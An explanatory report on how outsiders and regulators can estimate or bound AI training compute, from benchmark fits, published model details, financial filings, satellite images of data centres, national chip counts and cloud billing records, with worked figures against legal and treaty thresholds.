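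The benchmark method is less accurate. Epoch AI takes models whose training compute it knows and fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. To estimate another model's compute, it finds the value on each curve that matches the model's score, then takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch treated Llama 3.1 405B's compute as unknown, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third too low. Across all the test models, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, so a regulator relying on it would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

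### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, this came to $5.6 million, which many people in the industry thought was too low to be true. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which US export controls barred it from buying.

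Anyone can check the reported GPU-hours against the model's size and training data. Each token passes through 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, and outsiders can confirm both numbers because DeepSeek released the weights. The company says it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. It attributes 2.664 million of the GPU-hours to this stage. Each chip therefore had to sustain 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 35% of its peak with 16-bit numbers or 17% with the 8-bit numbers DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic.

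These rates are unremarkable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training on H800s. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 hours, the claim would not have been credible, because each chip would have had to run at more than 90% of its 8-bit peak.

The check shows only that the reported hours were enough for the reported work. Either figure could still be false, and only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used. If it had trained on 30 trillion, twice the stated number, the same hours would still have been enough at about 35% of the 8-bit peak. It could also have spent more hours than it reported and used the chips less efficiently. However, V3 would have needed about 45 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek's token count would then be badly wrong, and either its reported hours would be too,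 or its engineers would have reached 53% of the 8-bit peak on chips with slow connections.

Wang's claim, even if true, doesn't contradict DeepSeek's. Pre-training would take 54 days on the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek described. A fleet of 50,000 chips of similar speed could do it in a little over two days, leaving the chips available for other work the rest of the year.

The dispute was partly about what the $5.6 million covered. DeepSeek's own report says that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of spending on research and development (R&D) compute at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the R&D compute behind V3 cost about $25–58 million. Those who thought $5.6 million was too little to develop such a model were probably right,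 but that is no reason to doubt the GPU-hours reported for the final run.

### Grok 4

xAI did not publish Grok 4's parameter count or number of training tokens, so Epoch AI estimated its training compute from the hardware. It began with the previous model, Grok 3, which it estimated took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on xAI's statements about its Memphis cluster and the length of training. Epoch lists Grok 3 as the first model in its data to pass 10^26 FLOP.

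At Grok 4's launch in July 2025, xAI showed a slide in which Grok 4 used the same amount of compute for pre-training as Grok 3, and about the same amount for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI scaled up its figures for Grok 3 and estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. It estimates the total training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Whether the hours and the total are consistent depends on the number format, which xAI does not appear to have disclosed. With 16-bit numbers, 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million hours would require 57% utilisation, which is above Epoch's usual range and far above Meta's average. With 8-bit numbers, it would require about 28%, which is more plausible.

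The estimate also depends on whether the slide compared operations or chip time, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. If half of the 246 million hours went to pre-training at 40% utilisation and half to reinforcement learning at 10%, all with 16-bit numbers, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half of Epoch's estimate.

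Epoch calls xAI's statements "often vague" and says the uncertainty is significant. If the estimate is off by a factor of three, the total could be anywhere from 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27, and Grok 4 would still be over the American and European thresholds. If it is off by a factor of ten, the total could be as low as 5 × 10^25, and an official applying a law with a 10^26 threshold would need better evidence.

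Epoch also estimated that training cost $490 million, and got the same figure from rental prices as from the price of the chips plus electricity. This agreement doesn't confirm the compute estimate, because both calculations start from the same 246 million chip-hours, as does Epoch's estimate that training used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An electricity meter reading from the site would be independent evidence if someone could separate the training run's consumption from the site's other uses.

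The estimate exists because xAI wanted people to know how much compute it had used, so the main risk is probably exaggeration. A developer trying to stay under a threshold would want to understate its compute and would have no reason to show such a slide.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August without disclosing parameter counts, training tokens or GPU-hours for either. Epoch concluded that GPT-5, the stronger model, had used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

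Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. At 30–50% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, those ranges give 0.9 × 10^26 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP, with a middle value of about 2.6 × 10^26. The images may not have covered all the chips. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company had to train across several.

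Epoch's 2025 list of large models puts GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the middle value of the hardware-based estimate. Epoch apparently derived this figure from benchmark scores. That method estimates how much compute a typical model would need to score as well, so it underestimates the compute of a model that gained unusually little from its training, as GPT-4.5 seems to have done. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

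Public evidence doesn't identify a cluster or training period for GPT-5, so Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reasons from OpenAI's resources and incentives. New reinforcement learning methods, which appeared around September 2024, made extra post-training so effective that, by Epoch's rough estimate, a developer could cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match the performance that previously required $200 million and $2 million.

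A newer model can therefore be better with less compute, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Each post-training experiment takes more compute on a larger model, and OpenAI would have needed more good training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch infers that OpenAI took a smaller model and post-trained it as far as it could before August.

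The argument is weakest on how far OpenAI scaled up post-training. In Epoch's illustration, the smaller model's total would equal the larger one's if post-training grew about 90-fold, from $2 million to $182 million. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, 90-fold growth takes about eight months, and GPT-5 came out eleven months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. So the conclusion depends on whether the shortages of data, experiments and time held OpenAI back. They probably did, but Epoch has no measurement of GPT-5's post-training.

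The comparison also covers only the final training runs. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because its yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An observer tracking OpenAI's spending would have seen it rise while the training run that the law counts got smaller.

Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models such as GPT-5. These models gain much of their ability by generating long chains of intermediate steps before answering, so their scores no longer relate to training compute in the same way. Because the leading developers now mostly sell reasoning models, outsiders have lost the only method that requires nothing from the developer.

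### Less disclosure since 2025

In 2025, Epoch listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It considered its estimates "high-precision" for nine of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and could not give a figure for eight others. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out.

Nobody appears to have published an outside estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI also reported that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest run by July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either growth has slowed or the largest runs are no longer publicly known, and there isn't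 enough public evidence to tell which.

### Financial filings

Denain and Wu's figures for Z.ai and MiniMax come from the documents the two companies filed before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. These figures deserve more trust than those in a launch presentation, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their costs and face legal penalties for misstating them. However, the filings reported only total R&D compute spending, $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax. To work out the share that went to final training runs, Denain and Wu had to estimate the compute of each model separately and convert it to dollars. They could do this because both companies publish most of their models.

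One closed model can make a large difference to an estimate. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's video generator, Hailuo 02, cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Leaving out MiniMax's video models would lower the company's share for final runs from 22.6% to about 12%.

Denain and Wu hoped that the share offerings then expected from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would reveal more. Anthropic's prospectus, published in October 2026, confirms some earlier estimates of the company's spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relied on press reports that Anthropic had spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and allowed for an error of about 20%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes a figure of $7.3 billion from the prospectus. That is only 7% higher, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same costs.

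The prospectus is much less useful for estimating a training run. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve customers. The remaining $6.57 billion covers training and research, the company's internal use of Claude, and free access for the public. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one pool. It doesn't disclose how many of each it has, how much power they draw, or how it divides the pool's cost between training and serving.

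An outsider can still try to convert dollars into FLOP. At Denain and Wu's price of $1.50–3 per GPU-hour, $6.57 billion would buy 2.2–4.4 billion hours on H100s. At 16-bit precision and 30–50% utilisation, that comes to about 2–8 × 10^27 FLOP. If final runs took the same share as at the other three companies, together they used between 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP. This suggests that Anthropic could afford a run well above 10^26 FLOP, but the total may cover several models and doesn't show how much compute any one of them used.

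The conversion is even less reliable for later months because of prices. An amended prospectus of 2 November put compute and infrastructure spending at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent about $9.9 billion in the third quarter, more than in the first half. About $5 billion of that paid for short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, so the jump in spending overstates the growth in computation.

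## Bounding what a site or a country could train from its chips and power supply

Anthropic does not disclose how many chips it uses, but anyone can buy satellite images of one of the places where it rents them. That site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users, and puts the site's IT power at 946 MW, unchanged as of September 2026. IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment can draw, not counting cooling. It limits how many chips a site can run, and therefore how much computation any training run there could use in a given time.

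### From satellite images to megawatts

Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguish a large AI data centre from a warehouse. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI finds candidate sites through news reports, company announcements and free satellite images, which are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. It then buys images with a resolution of about 30 cm and counts the cooling units and the fans on each.

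Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how much power the chips can draw. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its size and its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. In September 2025, for example, Epoch counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 MW.

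Analysts can check estimates from the images against permits. Operators usually need an air quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and the application often states their number and capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from seven towers, almost exactly the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit. But plans may change after a permit is filed, and some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they need at peak.

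Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be half or double the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its model gave 77–118% of that figure. This comparison probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch had tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch also reports that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, which gives a range of about 680 to 1,320 MW for a site estimated at 946 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch once calculated 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the work exactly, since the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch has not published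 detailed instructions for analysing the images.

The estimate for Colossus 2 is probably more accurate, because it relies on figures that the owner gave to investors. SpaceX's prospectus describes two clusters of 110,000 Nvidia chips each, drawing about 210 and 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 chips and 400 MW. That makes 440,000 chips and 830 MW for the servers. Epoch AI's standard allowance of 14% for other IT equipment brings the total to 946 MW. Epoch also calculated from the images that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the power supply about 900 MW. The images show that SpaceX had built enough to run the chips it described, but an observer with only the images would have had a less precise figure.

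Part of the power supply is in another state. Cleanview, which tracks data centres and their power sources, traces it to a former Duke Energy plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that has its own lines to the data centre. An observer who relied on the Memphis utility's records would have missed it.

Satellite images can also expose exaggerated claims about capacity. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image from Epoch AI showed only about 350 MW of cooling. Epoch's record lists IT power at 239 MW that month. IT power had roughly quadrupled by mid-June, and Epoch has since raised its figure to 1,246 MW, so an estimate a few months old can be badly out of date.

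### From megawatts to days

To compare sites with different chips, Epoch converts each site's chips to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Each chip at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so 440,000 of them make 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Together they can perform 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second at 8 bits, or half that at 16 bits.

If this whole site worked on one training run at 40% utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.6 days with 16-bit numbers and 1.3 days with 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. At 20% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, it would take just over five days. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site nearby, had 100,000 H100-equivalents when it opened in September 2024 and would have needed 29 days at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity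 of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since then.

When nobody has disclosed the number of chips, Epoch works it out from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead).

The overhead covers the rest of the server and the network, and Epoch uses a factor of 1.74 for many chips. Epoch infers the chip type from what the company was buying about three months before the site opened. A wrong guess matters because some chips do far more computation per watt than others. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the latter about a Chinese site with Huawei's Ascend chips, give figures that show the difference.

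| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent | Days to 10^26 FLOP (16-bit, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW | 2.6 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1.2 kW | 11 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW | 36 |

An observer who knew only that a site had 100 MW of IT power could estimate its computing capacity at anywhere from 48,000 to 118,000 H100-equivalents.

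### The smallest site that could reach 10^26 FLOP

The same calculation in reverse gives the smallest site that could complete a run of a given size before a deadline. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 useful 16-bit operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. Reaching 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 32,500 chips in 90 days, or about 8,000 in a year. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW including servers and network switches, or 1.5 kW per chip. The smallest site would then need about 49 MW of IT power for a 90-day run and 12 MW for a year-long one. Cooling would add 20–40% to the site's peak power demand.

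These figures assume that every chip is used for the training run from beginning to end. They also depend on the type of chip, the number format and the utilisation.

| Chips and assumptions | IT power for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips at Horinger, 16-bit, 40% | 68 MW | 17 MW |
| H100s, 16-bit, 40% | 49 MW | 12 MW |
| Colossus 2's chips, 16-bit, 40% | 28 MW | 7 MW |
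| H100s, 8-bit, 40% | 24 MW | 6 MW |
| Colossus 2's chips, 8-bit, 50% | 11 MW | 2.7 MW |

A verifier who wants to rule out a training run has to use the last row unless they know which chips the site has. At a site with 5 MW of IT power and H100s, a 16-bit run to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation would take about two and a half years. If the site had the chips used at Colossus 2, an 8-bit run of the same size at 50% utilisation would take less than seven months. Identifying the chips and the number format would narrow the range more than measuring the power, however accurately.

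For a large site, a capacity bound can only exclude runs far above today's legal thresholds. Based on Epoch's dated record of construction, Colossus 2 could have performed about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, or 8.8 × 10^27 with 8-bit numbers at 50%, between the start of its first cluster in October 2025 and the end of June 2026. If SpaceX's chip counts are right, nobody had trained a model there with 10^28 FLOP by that date. But a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size that the earlier growth trend predicted for July, was possible.

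Capacity also doesn't show what a large site is doing. A 90-day run to 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 3% of Colossus 2, leaving the rest to answer customers' questions or train other models. Researchers sometimes use thermal images from drones to tell whether a data centre is operating, but chips give off heat whether they are training a model or running one. Epoch AI says that the sites it tracks typically average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. This lowers the likely total computation but doesn't show how much of it is training. Outsiders often don't know whose work a site is doing, since developers rent capacity under secret agreements.

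### The thresholds in a proposed treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower thresholds than any current law. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. DeepSeek-V3 used more than three times the first limit. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

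| Threshold | H100s needed for 90 days | IT power | H100s needed for a year | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,500 | 49 MW | 8,000 | 12 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 490 kW | 80 | 120 kW |
| 10^23 FLOP | 33 | 49 kW | 8 | 12 kW |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 6 kW | 1 | 1.5 kW |

All these figures assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. Colossus 2 would pass the 10^24 limit in about 38 minutes, so an observer cannot tell from its capacity whether it complies.

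The treaty would therefore require each country to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility within 120 days, rather than rely on finding suspiciously large sites. Inspectors could monitor the clusters there. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues expect this limit to make an illegally large run on unmonitored chips infeasibly slow.

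That holds for the main ban but not for the lower thresholds. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, or two years with 8-bit numbers at 50%. They would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in about six months on the slower assumptions and 73 days on the faster ones. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore take a published model and train it further than the treaty allows. The same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days on the slower assumptions and about a week on the faster ones, which matches the estimate by Scher and colleagues. They chose this threshold partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but a capacity bound can't rule out deliberate violations.

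Low thresholds also have to keep falling to limit what models can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would be enough in about four years to train a model as capable as one trained today with 10^26. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods.

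### Counting a country's chips

A national bound comes from adding up chips instead of megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* uses Epoch's sales and production data, which show 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, further work could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

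If each of the 1.1 million chips attributed to China matched an H100, together they would have about the capacity of Colossus 2. In a year they could perform 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP with 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. Adding a million untraced chips would raise this to 2.6 × 10^28. The bound is proportional to the number of chips, so an error in the count produces the same percentage error in the bound. Assuming 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation instead of 16-bit numbers at 30% more than triples the bound. Combining the uncertainty in chip count, precision and utilisation gives a range of about 1 × 10^28 to 6.6 × 10^28 FLOP.

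Domestic chip production currently adds little to China's total computing capacity. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computation from each gigabyte, which makes its output roughly 200 times Huawei's. The ratio falls to about 100 by 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would rise to 11% of Nvidia's. An observer who tracked only finished chips crossing the border could therefore miss smuggled memory and underestimate China's capacity.

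Legal exports could change the total much more. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so exports on that scale would nearly quadruple the stock that Epoch attributes to China. These sales would leave records, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government also needs something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which sellers check who their buyers are, to learn how China uses its computing power and gets around the export rules.

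Estimates of smuggled chips have the widest range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The table shows what different numbers of smuggled chips could train if each matched an H100 and one operator had them all at one site.

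| Missing chips | Days to 10^26 FLOP (16-bit, 40%) | Most FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 140,000 | 21 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 300,000 | 10 | 3.7 × 10^27 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1.2 × 10^28 |

Smugglers sell to many buyers, so a given number of smuggled chips poses less danger than the table suggests. But even the low estimate of chips smuggled in a single year is enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out such a run over a year, a verifier could lose track of at most about 8,000 H100s. That is 0.7% of the chips that Epoch attributes to China, and no estimate of the national total is nearly that accurate.

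Software that reports where chips are could make an inventory more accurate. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a service that lets data-centre owners list their chips, monitor their condition and see where they are. Installation is optional, and an owner with something to hide would not install it. A report from a chip is useful evidence about that chip, but a missing report means little because honest owners may also choose not to use the software.

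A compulsory register would make a chip's failure to report more informative, because the verifier could compare the list of chips sold with the list of chips reporting. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that requires each country to list the location, type and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters. Countries would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues still want inspectors to find the chips in person first. They expect owners could get around remote checks, for instance by not updating the chips' firmware, as long as nobody knew where the chips were.

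### Sites that nobody has declared

Public lists of data centres have large gaps, even without deliberate concealment. *How to Catch a GPU* credits Epoch AI with locating sites that held 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. By December 2026, Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of global capacity, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial sites that Epoch has not yet studied, many of them below 100 MW. Some buildings are hard to measure even when their location is known. Amazon's standard data centre design can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside and Epoch's cooling model does not cover it.

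*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW if no one is trying to hide them. A site of that size, which the paper equates with 10,000 H100s, typically has large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100 kW site fits in a shipping container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, in which a satellite image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

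Electricity records have a similar limit because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills draw a high, steady load, as data centres do. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, few enough for a verifier to examine one by one. Above 100 kW, the estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses also draw about 100 kW.

A year-long run to 10^26 FLOP on H100s needs 12 MW, which is close to the detection limit of 10 MW. With newer chips or 8-bit numbers, the smallest site that could do this run falls below the limit. A site needs only 120–490 kW to reach the treaty's ban at 10^24 FLOP, far below what this method can detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of about eight H100s and calls them "effectively undetectable".

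An operator who actively hides a site makes detection harder at every size. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide. Even the smaller site could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten months.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Such a site would need 150–200 MW and, by their estimate, 75–100 separate capsules. Existing projects are much smaller. Microsoft's largest test capsule drew 240 kW, and a commercial site off Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026. Power and cooling would be manageable at the larger scale. Repairs would be much harder, because engineers regularly have to unplug, clean and replace network parts by hand. While training Llama 3, Meta had an unexpected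 interruption about once every three hours. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but that would be expensive and slow.

Once such a site was running, an outside observer would have little evidence of it. Teague and colleagues calculate that in most open coastal water, the site would warm the surface by less than the temperature varies naturally. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5–20 km of the site, usually inside the country's territorial waters, and an observer could not tell a data centre from a wind farm by the hum of its electrical equipment alone.

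Building an underwater site would be much easier to notice than operating one. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20–30 of those can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Satellites can track these ships. Few shipyards can build the capsules, and repairs would bring ships back to the same place. Teague and colleagues therefore consider underwater sites a less likely way to break a treaty than underground sites or data centres disguised as ordinary industrial buildings. Sites on land may be easier to detect once they are operating, but they are easier to maintain, and a state could build them with much less unusual activity visible to satellites.

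## What cloud providers can tell from billing and usage records

A developer that rents chips instead of running its own data center leaves records with the cloud provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using those records much as financial regulators use bank records. Its account of what providers know is based on published privacy policies and interviews with six cloud companies.

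"Governing Through the Cloud" describes four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they protect models and data from theft. As record keepers, they retain information about who rented what. As verifiers, they check who the customer is and whether the chips are doing what the customer declared. As enforcers, they can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Record keeping and verification matter most for detecting training runs, and providers already keep most of the necessary records to bill customers and keep their machines working.

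| Record | Examples | Do providers have it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, network arrangement, hours | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Chip readings | How busy the processor and memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
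| Code and data | Model design, training text, settings | No, providers do not normally look | Unclear |

Heim and colleagues based the entries on falsification on their own judgement and did not test them. If they are right, a provider could know exactly how many chips a customer rented and still be wrong about who the customer was. Providers also see less when they rent out "bare metal" machines, on which the customer controls all the software. The provider still controls the network, but chip readings are harder to collect.

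### The bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP

Heim and colleagues propose classifying workloads in two stages. In the first stage, the provider looks only at billing data: how many chips the customer has, for how long, and whether a fast network connects them. When they wrote, an order for tens of thousands of connected chips was enough to suggest large-scale training.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. Rental prices vary with contract length, but at the $1.50–3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the run costs $105–210 million. To finish in 90 days, the customer needs about 32,500 chips and pays $35–70 million a month. Heim and colleagues give a higher figure of 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but that is 130 million GPU-hours, enough for about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At that utilisation, about 38,000 chips could complete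 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Few customers could place such an order without the provider noticing. It would cost about as much as Z.ai or MiniMax reported spending on all its R&D compute. An unknown company that wanted to spend that much on one run would probably have to negotiate with the provider's senior staff, who would want to know whether it could pay.

Billing records are less revealing when the customer is already large. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a run costing $105–210 million would be 1–2% of that quarter's spending. Billing data would make a new developer stand out, but an established developer's new run might be hard to distinguish from its ordinary use. Customers are also harder to pick out at lower thresholds. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, costs only $10–21 million, which many more companies can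 afford.

### From GPU-hours to an upper limit

Even when the provider has noticed the customer, 70 million GPU-hours are consistent with very different amounts of training.

| What the customer did with 70 million H100-hours | Compute of the largest training run |
|---|---|
| One run, 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation | 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One run, 16-bit, 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| A quarter of the hours on one run, the rest answering users | 2.5 × 10^25 |
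| Ten equal runs, 16-bit, 40% | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Research, with 9.6% of the hours on one final run | 0.96 × 10^25 |
| Only answering users | 0 |

The third and fifth rows also assume 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. The 9.6% figure is Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. If a customer used the same share of its hours for its final run, and its bill was large enough for 10^26 FLOP, that run would be just below the European threshold.

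The table also shows why assuming the usual 40% utilisation does not give a safe upper limit. A provider that flagged only customers with at least 70 million GPU-hours would miss a run that reached 10^26 FLOP more efficiently. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, such a run takes 28 million hours on H100s, or about 11 million on the chips at Colossus 2. To catch it, the provider would have to lower its threshold to that level, and more of the customers it questioned would have done nothing reportable.

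Heim and colleagues call this calculation the theoretical compute budget, because it shows how much computation the customer could have done. The provider calculates what they call the empirical budget from machine measurements, such as counts of the operations each chip performed. This removes the need to guess utilisation, but the result is still an upper limit on training compute, since some of the operations may have had nothing to do with training.

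Other records can narrow the limit. Two groups of chips with no connection between them could not have worked together on one synchronous run. Heavy traffic between a cluster and outside machines might mean that the customer is serving users, or that machines elsewhere are taking part in the training. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total, because a customer could start a run with one provider and finish it with another, which is a form of structuring. A customer who rents 32,500 H100s for 30 days will not reach 10^26 FLOP at the usual 40% utilization, but would reach it in 90 days at the same rate.

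### Finer classification

In the second stage, the provider tries to determine what the chips are doing. It first lists its cluster types that are large enough for frontier training. There may be only a few. It runs or simulates known workloads on each type and records the power, network traffic and chip activity. It uses these records to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories. When a customer rents one of these clusters, the provider confirms the customer's identity, asks what the cluster is for and checks the answer with the thresholds or classifier. If the result is uncertain, staff investigate.

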